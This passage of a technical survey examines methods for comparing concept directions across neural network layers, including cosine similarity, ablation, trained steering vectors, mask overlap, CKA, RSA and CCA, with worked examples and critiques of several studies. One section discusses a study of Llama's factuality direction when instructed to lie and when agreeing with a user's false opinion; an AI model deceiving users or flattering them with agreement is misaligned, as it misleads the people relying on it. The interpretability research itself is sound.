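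As Henry acknowledges, the comparison between 0.285 and 0.970 is uneven. The 0.970 comes from the layer where the two sets are furthest apart and the vector is easiest to estimate, whereas vectors at the start of a segment are noisier. According to the formula from the previous section, the self-similarity at the entry layer would have to be about 0.08 for noise alone to reduce a true cosine of 1 to 0.285. It would probably have to be even lower, because both vectors come from the same sentences, whose peculiarities persist in the residual stream and raise the cosine. So in most cases the direction at the end of a segment probably differs from the direction at the start.

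How much the direction differs between a segment's entry and exit is harder to measure, because the average depends on where Henry sets the segment boundaries. Longer segments have lower entry-exit cosines (the correlation is −0.53), so different settings for finding the segments would change the average even if the models stayed the same. The average also depends on the order of averaging. Henry averages within each combination first and gets 0.285, but pooling all segments directly gives 0.342. The largest change between two neighbouring layers is a more reliable measure because it hardly depends on segment length. The cosine between neighbours averages 0.62 at that step.

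Henry interprets these results as a direction that rotates while the model assembles the concept. But by the addition formula, the cosine would also be 0.285 if the layers in a segment removed nothing and added a vector at right angles to the entry vector and 3.4 times as long, so the entry-exit cosine can't distinguish replacement from accumulation.

### Does the direction settle?

Henry calls the vector at the end of a segment the settled direction. The next layer is the handoff layer. If the direction has settled, its cosine with the vector at the handoff layer should be high. The average across all 1,091 segments is 0.906, but this includes the last segment of every combination, which ends at the model's final layer. These 493 segments (45.2 percent) have no next layer, so the calculation compares the final layer with itself and returns exactly 1. The other 598 values average 0.828, and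 only about half of them exceed 0.85. Each compares only adjacent layers, so they can't show whether the direction persists to the output.

To test whether these vectors matter to the model, Henry removed them from its activations, a procedure known as ablation. For a direction u of length 1, ablation replaces an activation h with

h − (h · u) u,

which sets the component along u to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Removing the concept direction at the handoff layer reduced the separation S at the final layer by 66.3 percent on average, against 0.07 percent for random directions. In every combination tested, the concept direction had a larger effect than all ten random ones.

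The effect is clearly specific to the direction, but the contrast between the two percentages is a poor measure of its strength. A random direction in d dimensions accounts for only about 1/d of an activation's squared length, or 0.02 to 0.2 percent at these models' widths, so removing it was bound to do almost nothing. The 66.3 percent figure also excludes 21 combinations, mostly from the GPT-2 family, in which ablation did not reduce the separation. Henry measured separation inside the network, so the result does not show that ablation would change the model's text.

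Ablation also doesn't show that the handoff layer is a special place to extract a direction. Ablating at handoff layers beat ablating at the layers of peak separation in 341 of 493 combinations, or 69.2 percent. However, a handoff layer is never earlier than the peak before it, and a later ablation leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild what was removed, so the advantage may come from depth. Henry's original control for depth doesn't rule this out. Handoff layers won 94.5 percent of the time in its latest run, but it compared ablating an average of 2.57 handoff layers with ablating a single layer that was usually much earlier in the network.

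The corrected control matches every handoff layer with another layer at a similar depth. The handoff layers did better in 263 of 493 combinations, or 53.3 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). Henry therefore withdrew the claim and now attributes the handoff layers' advantage over the peak mostly to depth. The choice of handoff layer is also unstable. In a check on eight models, two halves of the same data led to the same layer only 55.2 percent of the time.

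### Directions under two instructions

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, also describe directions that rotate across layers, but they measure the cosine between two vectors from the same layer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to lie. For each instruction, they computed a factuality direction at every layer as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. The cosine between the two directions starts near 1, begins to fall around layer 9 of 32, and ends close to −1.

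Because both vectors come from one layer, the free choice of axes is not a problem, and the same measurement would work in a plain network. But it does not measure how far either direction has moved since an earlier layer. If both turned by 90 degrees together, c_l would stay at 1.

The fall also doesn't require any direction to rotate. Suppose the model has one fixed direction for whether a statement is true, (1, 0), and another for the answer it is about to give, (0, 1). A true statement leads to the answer "true" under honesty and "false" under lying. If s is the strength of the answer component, the factuality direction is (1, s) in the honest condition and (1, −s) in the lying condition, and their cosine is

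(1 − s²) / (1 + s²).

As s grows from 0 to 1 to 3, the cosine falls from 1 to 0 to −0.8. Two fixed directions with changing weights thus give the same curve as a smooth rotation. This account would also fit a similar fall that Yang and colleagues found in a spatial task. The model had to say whether an object was on Alice's left or right, or on Bob's. Bob sat opposite Alice, so here too the correct answers were reversed.

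Yang and colleagues summarised each curve by its largest drop from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half. This drop can be at most 2. To see how large a drop could arise by chance, they shuffled the labels (true or false, left or right) 10,000 times and recomputed everything.

| Task | Average largest drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
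| Answering from another person's viewpoint | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's false opinion | 1.16 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination (intended as a negative control) | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

In the task on agreeing with the user, 63 percent of the shuffles gave a drop at least as large as the real one. This result is therefore no evidence of rotation, although Yang and colleagues count the task among those that show it. They expected no rotation in the hallucination task, which compared questions the model reliably answered correctly with ones it reliably got wrong. The drop there was smaller but statistically significant. They argue that the cosine is less informative in this case because the activations form curves instead of two clusters along a line. They may be right, but then the test does not separate the tasks as they intended.

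The null baseline is high partly because the measure takes the largest of many differences and because vectors from shuffled labels still align with the high-variance axes. Whatever their cause, the lying and viewpoint results exceed this baseline.

These curves also show changes of sign, which Henry's absolute values can hide. Within one layer, the sign depends only on which sentences one labels positive, which is Henry's reason for ignoring it. But the labels are the same at every layer, so a change of sign between two layers is a real change in the direction. If a direction turned from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the absolute entry-exit cosine would be 1, the same as for no rotation, even though adding the early vector at the later layer would push activations away from the concept. With absolute values, the curve for lying would fall from 1 to 0 and climb back to nearly 1.

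Taking absolute values also prevents positive and negative cosines from cancelling. Two segments with cosines of 0.3 and −0.3 average 0.3 in Henry's statistic, but would average 0 if the signs were kept. An average of 0.285 could therefore come from directions that mostly keep part of their original orientation, or from a mixture in which many have partly reversed.

### Trained steering vectors

One can also pass a vector through the network's own layers before comparing it with other vectors. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors that improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. Each training run used reinforcement learning to adjust one vector s_i, added to the residual stream at layer i, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Vectors at many different layers improved accuracy by similar amounts. One possible explanation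 is that an early vector turns into the later one as it passes through the network.

To find out, Sinii and colleagues added s_i at layer i and recorded how much the activation changed at a later layer l. They then took the cosine between this shift and s_l, the vector trained separately at layer l, and averaged it over the data. Their table therefore does not contain direct cosines between s_i and s_l. Both vectors in each comparison belong to layer l, and one of them is the effect of s_i after the intervening layers have processed it. These are some of the values for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose layers run from 0 to 27:

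| Layer of the trained vector | 1 layer later | 2 layers later | 4 layers later | 8 layers later | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 14 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that early vectors do not turn into the later ones, and that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. The low cosines support the first conclusion better than the second. A fair upper limit for comparing these cosines would be the cosine between two vectors trained separately at the same layer, since training might find several different vectors that work equally well. Sinii and colleagues tested this possibility at layers 14 and 15 by training new vectors at right angles to the originals, and these did not reach the same accuracy. This makes it less likely that completely unrelated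 vectors work equally well, but partly different ones still might.

Another of their results complicates the idea that the vectors work through different mechanisms. At the final layer, the average shifts caused by vectors from any two earlier layers had a cosine of at least 0.75. Only the shift from the vector trained at the final layer differed much, with a cosine of about 0.21 to the others. Vectors that looked nearly unrelated at earlier layers can therefore push the final activation in similar directions.

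### Gradual change and averages

In most of these measurements, similarity declines over several layers, including in the Llama 2 heatmaps, the trained steering vectors and the cosine between honest and lying directions. In Henry's measurements, similarity averages 0.83 across a single step out of a segment and 0.285 across a whole segment. One would expect a running sum to change gradually whatever the concept, so this pattern is weak evidence about how a model forms concepts.

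Results that accumulation at right angles cannot produce are more informative. A negative cosine between two layers is one example, because it means that later layers added something pointing against the earlier vector. An abrupt drop is also informative. If contributions were at right angles, Henry's average of 0.83 for one step would require a single layer to add a contribution about two thirds as long as the sum of everything before it. With equal contributions, a layer halfway through a deep network would add far less.

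All the concept directions in this section are also averages over inputs, and an average can change in ways that no single input does. Sinii and colleagues measured how well the average shift represents individual tokens. A vector added at layer 0 starts as the same shift for every token. By layer 25, the cosine between a token's shift and the average shift has fallen to 0.31, and it recovers to 0.57 at layer 27. If the parts of the tokens' shifts outside the average direction are unrelated to each other, a cosine of 0.31 with the average implies a cosine of only about 0.1 between the shifts of two tokens. The average at layer 25 still has a well-defined direction that can be compared with other layers, but it describes only a small part of any one token's shift.

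## Comparing concepts by the inputs they respond to

Vectors from layers of different widths cannot be compared entry by entry, but one can run the same images through both layers and compare how strongly each vector responds. If v is a concept vector at layer l and f_l(x) is the activation for image x, the response is the dot product

s_l(x) = v · f_l(x).

A concept vector gives one response per image, so a hundred images produce a list of a hundred responses at each layer, whatever the layer's width. The correlation between the lists from two layers measures how similarly their concept vectors respond to the images.

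Comparing reading directions by the inputs they respond to also removes the dependence on arbitrary axes, because a change of axes alters the direction and the activations in ways that cancel in their dot product. The responses of writing directions still depend on the axes.

For a reading direction u at one layer and v at another, the correlation between their responses is

uᵀ Σ₁₂ v / √( (uᵀ Σ₁ u)(vᵀ Σ₂ v) ),

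where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the two layers and Σ₁₂ contains the covariance of every neuron in the first with every neuron in the second. If both vectors come from the same layer, this is the whitened cosine for reading directions, so response correlation extends whitening to pairs of layers. RSA and CKA also rely on shared inputs, but they compare whole arrangements of concepts or inputs instead of one concept at a time.

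### Five images and two vectors

Suppose "striped" has one vector in a layer of width 512 and another in a layer of width 2,048.

| Image | Response at the early layer | Response at the late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 | 1 |
| Striped shirt | 1 | 2 |
| Brick wall | 0 | 0 |
| White cup | −1 | −2 |
| Clear sky | −2 | −1 |

Both columns average 0, so the correlation is the sum of the products, 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8, divided by √(10 · 10) = 10. That gives 0.8.

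Five images are too few to conclude much from this. The late responses can be ordered in 120 ways, and 8 of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a correlation that high would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. For N images, the correlation between unrelated responses has a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.5 for five images and 0.07 for 200.

### Overlap between masks

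A convolutional layer produces a response at every position of its grid, so one can also compare where in an image two concepts respond. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) does this with automatically extracted concepts to compare different networks, but the same steps work for two layers of one network.

They start with the activations at all grid positions of a set of images, which form a matrix A with one column per filter. They approximate it by a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

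A ≈ U W.

Each row of W is a concept vector, and U contains the strength of each concept at each position. For a new image, the strengths of one concept form a coarse map. Mikriukov and colleagues rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and keep the pixels above a threshold. The result is a mask M. The similarity of concept i at one layer and concept j at another is the average intersection over union of their masks on N test images:

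(1/N) Σ_k |M_i^k ∩ M_j^k| / |M_i^k ∪ M_j^k|.

For example, two masks of 100 pixels that share 60 have a union of 140 and a score of 0.43.

The three networks were the object detectors YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, which differ in architecture but had all learned from MS COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. For one of the tests, Mikriukov and colleagues extracted five concepts per layer from 100 portraits in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and measured the overlap on another 100. They named the concepts after looking at the masks. These are the overlaps in percent at a threshold of 0.25:

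| Concept | YOLOv5 and SSD | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | SSD and Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 60.9 | 81.8 | 62.7 |
| Upper face | 68.7 | 64.8 | 53.3 |
| Lower face | 65.6 | 49.1 | 38.9 |
| Neck | 50.7 | 73.2 | 48.1 |
| Hair | 49.4 | 52.4 | 48.3 |
| Highest overlap between different concepts | 26.2 | 37.6 | 40.8 |

Mikriukov and colleagues report a one-to-one correspondence between the concepts. The correspondence is clear in the first two columns but weaker in the third, where SSD's "neck" overlaps more with Faster R-CNN's "lower face" (40.8) than SSD's "lower face" does (38.9). These are the best cases, because the researchers chose the layers for their similarity after inspecting the results. At another pair of layers, one SSD concept overlapped by at most 5.7 percent with any YOLOv5 concept. On the more varied MS COCO photographs, some concepts had no recognisable meaning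 or no counterpart, although "legs", "head" and "background" had counterparts.

The null baseline, the overlap expected by chance, depends on the size of the masks. Two unrelated masks that each cover a share p of the image overlap by about p/(2 − p), which is 5 percent if each covers a tenth of the image and 33 percent if each covers half. A large concept such as "background" therefore scores higher by chance. Portraits also raise the baseline because faces tend to occupy the same part of the frame, so a mask that always marked the centre would overlap well with the mask from a real face detector. One could measure this effect by comparing each mask with masks from other images, but Mikriukov and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

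They did vary the threshold for YOLOv5 and SSD:

| Concept | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 60.9 | 30.7 | 6.4 |
| Upper face | 68.7 | 61.7 | 40.3 |
| Lower face | 65.6 | 58.8 | 33.2 |
| Neck | 50.7 | 31.7 | 7.9 |
| Hair | 49.4 | 42.4 | 20.5 |

"Background" falls from third place to last, so even the ranking of the concepts depends on the threshold. Mikriukov and colleagues interpret a small drop as a sign of a robust concept. But part of the drop occurs because a higher threshold shrinks the masks, and the same misalignment reduces overlap more when masks are smaller. Two squares of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, overlap by 67 percent, while two squares of 4 by 4 with the same shift overlap by only 33 percent. Some misalignment is inevitable when the two layers have grids of different sizes. A higher threshold also reduces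 false matches. The highest overlap between different concepts fell from 26.2 percent to 11.2 percent at a threshold of 0.5, which makes the match between the two "upper face" concepts more distinct.

### Correlated responses and relative depth

The second measure of Mikriukov and colleagues uses concepts chosen in advance. For each concept i they train a CAV at layer u and another at layer v, and take the cosine between each CAV and the activation of every test image k:

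c_u^i(k) = cos(CAV_u^i, x_{u,k}).

They then correlate the two series of cosines and average over the M concepts:

(1/M) Σ_i corr(c_u^i, c_v^i).

The training examples were patches showing legs, heads or torsos, cut from MS COCO photographs and pasted onto random noise. Patches showing four parts of the face were made the same way from CelebA. The test images were 200 MS COCO photographs.

When all 21 convolutional layers of SSD were compared with all 55 of YOLOv5, the highest correlations were between layers at similar relative depths. For example, a layer halfway through one network was most similar to a layer about halfway through the other. The paper concludes that similarity depends mainly on relative depth, but it presents the correlations as heatmaps without printed values, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge. Faster R-CNN was a partial exception, with high similarity in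 two separate regions, one near its beginning and one in the middle.

The mask results fit the rule only loosely. Mikriukov and colleagues list layers spread evenly over each network, numbered from 0 to 10. The best-matching layers for CelebA are number 3 in YOLOv5, between 5 and 6 in SSD, and number 9 in Faster R-CNN. The lists for YOLOv5 and SSD include layers added for detection after the main feature extractor. Relative depth depends on whether these layers are counted, and leaving them out would bring the three positions closer together.

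The correlation measure also lacks a baseline, because it only pairs each concept with itself. If "legs" in one layer correlated just as strongly with "torso" in another, the score would be the same. The cosine, unlike the dot product, also changes when an activation grows perpendicular to the vector it is compared with. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same dot product with (1, 0), but their cosines with it are 1 and 0.32. Anything that lengthens activations this way in both layers, such as a cluttered picture, can therefore make the two series rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the concept. Finally, Mikriukov and colleagues used YOLOv5 to find the patches, which may favour concepts that YOLOv5 represents well.

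### Predicting a concept from another layer

Two layers can contain the same information but divide it into different concepts. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, address this with a method called RSVC. They cut images of one class into patches and factorise a layer's activations into ten concepts, much as above. Each concept then has a coefficient for every patch, which serves as its response. To test whether another network contains the concept, they try to predict these coefficients from that network's activations. They look for weights b that minimise

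(1/n) Σ_i (a_i · b − u_i)² + λ |b|₁,

where a_i is the other network's activation for patch i, u_i is the concept's coefficient, and |b|₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The second term pushes most weights to zero. The similarity score is the correlation between predicted and actual coefficients on images that were not part of the fit.

Another measure, which takes less computation than regression, correlates the concept's coefficients with those of each concept in the other network and keeps the highest value. Suppose one network has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, with response e + s, and the other has separate concepts with responses e and s. If e and s are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71. Regression can add the two separate concepts and reach a correlation of 1. In the opposite direction, regression can predict e from e + s with a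 correlation of only 0.71. The regression score therefore depends on the direction of prediction, and the difference can show which network separates the features more finely.

The correlation can also be too low because the ten extracted concepts leave out part of the activation. Kondapaneni and colleagues call the correlation a "noisy lower bound" on similarity, and the regression score was higher for most concepts in their comparison.

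A higher score is not necessarily better, because regression counts anything that a weighted sum of neurons can recover, even if the network never uses that sum. With more neurons than images, regression without the penalty can fit any responses exactly, including random ones, so the penalty and the held-out images are essential. If an earlier layer of a network predicted a concept in a later layer with a high score, that would mean the concept was already linearly readable in the earlier layer. This is a weaker claim than saying that the earlier layer represented it as a concept of its own.

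Two copies of the vision transformer DINO, fine-tuned on bird photographs with different random seeds, had an average similarity of 0.89, which serves as the reference value for self-similarity. DINO and MAE, a transformer pretrained differently, had an average similarity of 0.80.

Kondapaneni and colleagues also checked whether prediction errors affected classification. They replaced one concept's coefficients with the predicted ones and ran the network's classifier on the result. Poor predictions changed the output if the concept was important for the class and had hardly any effect otherwise.

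Their results suggest that the rule about relative depth may hold only for networks with similar architectures. They compared many pairs of layers using the correlation that takes less compute. For networks of the same type but different sizes, similarity followed relative depth. But the first 26 of 49 layers in ResNet-50 (about half) were most similar to the first 4 of 12 layers (a third) in a small vision transformer.

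### The choice of test images

In the example with five images, leaving out the cup and the sky lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5, although neither vector has changed, because most of the correlation came from the difference between striped and plain images. A test set with many plain images therefore tends to give a high correlation. Testing only on striped images shows whether the two vectors also give similar rankings of how striped the images are.

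Selecting images that activate a vector strongly creates a different bias. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested measures of how well a description fits a neuron. These measures also compare the neuron's activations with labels for whether each input contains the described concept. In one test, they added false labels at random until twice as many inputs were labeled as having the concept, which should lower the score. With evenly sampled inputs, the correlation fell for 99.92 percent of neurons. When half the inputs were chosen from those that activated the neuron most, it fell for only 60.26 percent. For the same reason, a vector for "dog" and a vector for "animal" can look alike if the test set contains mostly dogs.

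Mikriukov and colleagues suggest rank correlation, which compares only the order of the responses, as an alternative to ordinary correlation. This is risky for rare concepts, because most inputs have nothing to do with the concept and their arbitrary order dominates the result. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well each score picked out the correct concept for neurons whose function they knew. Ordinary correlation averaged 0.88 and rank correlation 0.09, where 1 is perfect. Kondapaneni and colleagues found little difference between the two, perhaps because their patches came from images of a single class, in which the concepts were common.

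### Shared confounders

Two vectors can also agree when they respond to different things that occur together. Suppose one layer's vector responds only to stripes and the other's only to brightness. On the four images from the earlier table (plain or striped, dark or bright), their responses are (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1), with a correlation of 0. If the test set contains only the plain dark image and the striped bright one, the correlation is 1.

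If one can measure the confounder z, such as brightness, the partial correlation removes its linear effect:

(r_uv − r_uz r_vz) / √( (1 − r_uz²)(1 − r_vz²) ).

Here r_uv is the correlation between the two responses, and r_uz and r_vz are their correlations with z. If the responses correlate at 0.64 with each other and at 0.8 with brightness, the partial correlation is 0. Partial correlation only works for measured confounders, and the test set must include images in which the concept and the confounder occur separately.

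Kondapaneni and colleagues created such a separation in a controlled test. They trained one network on bird photographs in which 70 percent of the pictures of one species, the common eider, had a pink square. For a second network, half the pictures of every species had the square, so it didn't help tell species apart. Every test picture of an eider had the square, so on whole pictures of many species, the second network could have predicted the first network's "pink square" concept just by recognising eiders. On patches, only some of which contained the square, its predictions had a correlation of about 0 with the actual coefficients. Similarity was still high for two other eider concepts, the bird's black and white pattern and the water behind it.

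### A constant offset

A shared mean distorts the cosine between two series of responses, as it does between two activations. The early responses from the example, (2, 1, 0, −1, −2), have a correlation of −1 with their exact opposites, (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2). Adding 10 to every number leaves the correlation unchanged but raises the cosine from −1 to 490/510, or about 0.96. Correlation avoids this distortion because it subtracts each series' mean before taking the cosine.

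Oikarinen and colleagues demonstrated this failure on a network whose neurons had learned to detect named features of birds, such as wing colour. They added 1 to every activation and measured how well the cosine ranked correct pairs of neuron and concept above incorrect ones. They report a drop from 99.07 percent to 0.93 percent in the text, but from 0.8985 to 0.0443 in the table, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. These figures don't match, but in both cases the cosine becomes almost useless. Correlation scored 0.8883 before and after the change. They point out that the next layer's biases could cancel such an offset, so it need not change what the network does.

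The measure of Mikriukov and colleagues is only partly protected against offsets. It correlates the two series of cosines, so adding a constant to all the cosines has no effect. But adding an offset to the activations themselves can change how the images rank. With the CAV (1, 0), two images with activations (2, 2) and (1, 0) have cosines of 0.71 and 1. Adding (0, 10) to both activations changes the cosines to 0.16 and 0.10, so the first image now scores higher. Using dot products would avoid this, because the offset would add the same amount to every response.

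## Comparing the arrangement of many concepts at once

At one layer of an invented network, the vector for "cat" is (1, 0), "dog" is (0.8, 0.6) and "car" is (0, 1). The next layer turns all three by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Every concept now has a cosine of 0 with its own earlier vector, yet the cosines between concepts are the same as before:

| Pair | Cosine at the first layer | Cosine at the next layer |
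|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and car | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The matrix of these cosines is the layer's similarity table. Several measures compare the tables of two layers, and the choice of measure can change which of two layers is rated more similar to a third.

### Four measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008. One computes the similarity table at each layer, lists the k(k − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal for k concepts, and correlates the two lists:

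RSA = corr(s₁, s₂).

The comparison excludes the diagonal because its entries are always 1. Some researchers use the cosine between the two tables, or the sum of squared differences, instead of the correlation. The choice matters if all the cosines shrink by the same factor. For example, the lists (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.4, 0, 0.3) have a correlation of 1 but a sum of squared differences of 0.25.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of cosines. Let X and Y contain the concept vectors of two layers, with one row per concept and one column per axis, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

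CKA = |XᵀY|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|),

where |M| is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. This equals the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the two layers' tables of dot products. A concept with a long vector therefore counts for more in CKA than in RSA.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighting of each layer's axes (a reading direction, in the previous section's terms) so that the two resulting lists of scores correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of weightings whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, giving a series of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. SVCCA, a common variant, first reduces each layer to its principal components (the axes along which the points vary most), keeping enough of them to cover, say, 99 percent of the variance. It then applies CCA and averages the ρ's.

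For the Procrustes distance, one scales X and Y so that |X| = |Y| = 1 and looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest together:

d² = min |X − YQ|² = 2 − 2 · (sum of the singular values of XᵀY).

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes. If the layers differ in width, one can pad the narrower layer's vectors with zeros. Padding is harmless here because Q can turn the padded axes in any direction, though it did not help in comparing single vectors. One can also use the fitted Q to map vectors from one layer to the other.

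| Change to one layer | RSA on cosines | Linear CKA | CCA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating, reflecting or reordering the axes | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying all vectors by one positive number | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplying each concept's vector by its own positive number | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Adding one vector to every concept | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
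| Stretching one axis | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |

RSA is also unaffected by adding the same vector to every concept vector, provided the vectors are centred before cosines are taken. Stretching an axis can change the SVCCA score if it alters which principal components SVCCA keeps.

### How the measures disagree

Suppose four concepts have these vectors at three layers:

| Concept | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
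|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Dog | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| Car | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) |
| Truck | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 1) |

At layer A, a strong axis separates animals from vehicles and a weak one separates small things from large ones. Layer B has the same two axes with their strengths swapped. Layer C has the same strong axis as layer A, but its weak axis groups cats with trucks.

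| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (correlation) | −0.04 | 0.88 |
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Average canonical correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.63 | 0.63 |

By RSA and CKA, layer C is much more similar to layer A than layer B is. By CCA, B is more similar to A, and by the Procrustes distance, B and C are equally similar to it. CCA is the right choice for testing whether the same distinctions are linearly available at both layers, however faint they are. RSA and CKA are suited to testing whether the largest distinctions are the same. The Procrustes distance gives weak axes more influence than CKA does because it sums singular values, while CKA sums their squares.

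### Too few concepts

Four concepts are far too few for any of these scores to mean much. To find the null baseline, one shuffles the concept names at one layer, recomputes the score and repeats this many times. For linear CKA, the average over all shuffles has an exact formula:

√(D₁ D₂) / (k − 1).

D is a layer's effective number of dimensions, 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of variance along its principal components. Layers A, B and C each have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so D is 1.47 and the baseline is 0.49. The CKA of 0.47 between A and B is therefore no higher than we would expect if the names were assigned at random.

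Adding concepts lowers the baseline only if their vectors vary mainly along a few axes. Two unrelated sets of 171 random vectors in a space of width 4,096 have an expected CKA of about 0.96, because almost all pairs of vectors within each set are nearly perpendicular. A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonals of the tables and corrects for this high baseline, so its average under shuffling is 0.

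CCA fails when there are few concepts. If k concepts vary along at least k − 1 axes at both layers, every canonical correlation is 1, whatever the vectors are. SVCCA avoids this by discarding axes, but if it keeps m axes at each layer, the squared correlations still average m/(k − 1) when the concepts at one layer are shuffled. With 171 concepts and 85 axes, that average is 0.5.

When concepts are shuffled at random, the RSA score averages 0, but it varies widely if there are few concepts. Three concepts can be shuffled in only six ways, so a permutation test on them cannot give a p-value below 1/6. Ten concepts form 45 pairs and 171 form 14,535, but the pairs are not independent, because an error in the vector for "cat" affects every pair that contains it. A permutation test should therefore shuffle the concepts rather than the individual pairs.

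### Concepts or inputs

Most research with these measures uses one row per input instead of one row per concept. This allows thousands of rows and requires no concept vectors. But the score then reflects all the ways the inputs differ, including photo backgrounds and text length.

Suppose the activations at two layers vary along two axes. One, with a variance of 9, represents the background and is the same at both layers. The other, with a variance of 1, represents stripes at the first layer and something unrelated at the second. The CKA over many images is 81/82, or about 0.99, even though only the first layer represents stripes. Averaging each concept's activations over images with varied backgrounds would remove most of the background's influence. But it would also discard all differences among the striped images, so comparing concept vectors cannot replace comparing activations on individual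 images.

*Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) tested whether CKA is necessary when a transformer's layers all have the same width. It compared CKA with a simpler measure, the cosine similarity between an image's centred activations at two layers, averaged over images. In DeiT-S, an image transformer of width 384 trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both measures of similarity to the final layer rose in much the same way from the first layer to the last. Rotation affects the cosine but not CKA, so the paper concludes that the layers hardly rotate relative to one another, and attributes this to the residual connections.

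The agreement between the curves is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both measures would also rise if layers were more alike the closer they were to each other. On ImageNet, the average cosine between distant layers was close to 0. The agreement also doesn't imply that concept directions stay fixed across layers. For example, suppose an image's activation is (5, 1, 0) at one layer and (5, 0, 1) at the next, where the 1 represents stripes and the 5 represents everything else in the image. The cosine between the activations is 0.96, even though the cosine between the two directions for stripes is 0.

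### Concept distances in Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi compared similarity tables across networks in 2018. They scaled the Net2Vec vectors of 501 concepts to length 1, stacked them as the rows of a matrix W, and computed the distance between networks i and j as

D_ij = |W_i W_iᵀ − W_j W_jᵀ|².

This is the squared-difference form of RSA. Fong and Vedaldi applied it to eleven networks, each with one set of vectors from the yes-or-no task and one from the outlining task. They also included two sets from outside the networks, described in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*. The first was based on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Each concept's vector marks which of 1,664 nodes lie on its path through that hierarchy. The second came from Word2Vec, a method for learning word embeddings, which was trained on Wikipedia text.

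The yes-or-no vectors were closer to both language-based tables than the outlining vectors were. The yes-or-no vectors that differed most from the rest came from two networks trained without labels, one by tracking objects in video and one by predicting sound.

The two tasks also gave different neighbours for the same concept. In AlexNet, the concepts nearest to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) for the outlining vectors, but "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) for the yes-or-no vectors. Comparing two layers using a different task for each could therefore show a change in arrangement that comes only from the tasks.

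Squared differences also depend on the overall level of the cosines. WordNet vectors have no negative entries, so their cosines are never negative. A network whose concept vectors tend to have positive cosines would be closer to WordNet for that reason alone, even if its cosines ranked the pairs differently. Correlating the tables would have separated the effect of the overall level from that of the ranking.

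### Directions that turn together

The most direct evidence that concept directions can turn while keeping their relations to one another comes from a steering study, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026). The study constructed directions for risk-taking in nine ways, using four open-weight language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some directions came from instructions to take risks in a card game, some from the model's choices in that game, and some from descriptions of daring people or of personality traits.

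In all four models, the absolute cosine between a direction and its counterpart in another layer fell from about 0.5 when the layers were two apart to nearly the level of random vectors when they were eight apart. The one exception was a direction averaged over answers the model gave while playing a risk-seeking character, which kept an absolute cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even between layers 14 to 16 apart. How quickly a direction changes across layers therefore depends partly on the method used to construct it.

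Within every layer, directions from the same family of methods were similar, and directions from different families were mostly close to perpendicular. Kocielnik and colleagues fitted a regression to 1,296 cosines. The pair of families explained 60 percent of the variation, relative depth a further 4.5 percent, and the choice of model 0.6 percent.

The near-zero cosines between families are weak evidence about whether directions turn together across layers, because unrelated directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular anyway. The evidence has to come from the high cosines within families, which rose between about a quarter and half of the way through the network and then levelled off. The grouping stayed the same while the groups became tighter, and the tightening would barely affect a correlation between similarity tables. Part of the stability also comes from overlap between the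 methods. For example, two of the nine use the model's choices in the same game and differ mainly in how they compute the vector, so one would expect their directions to agree at any layer.

### Averaging over layers

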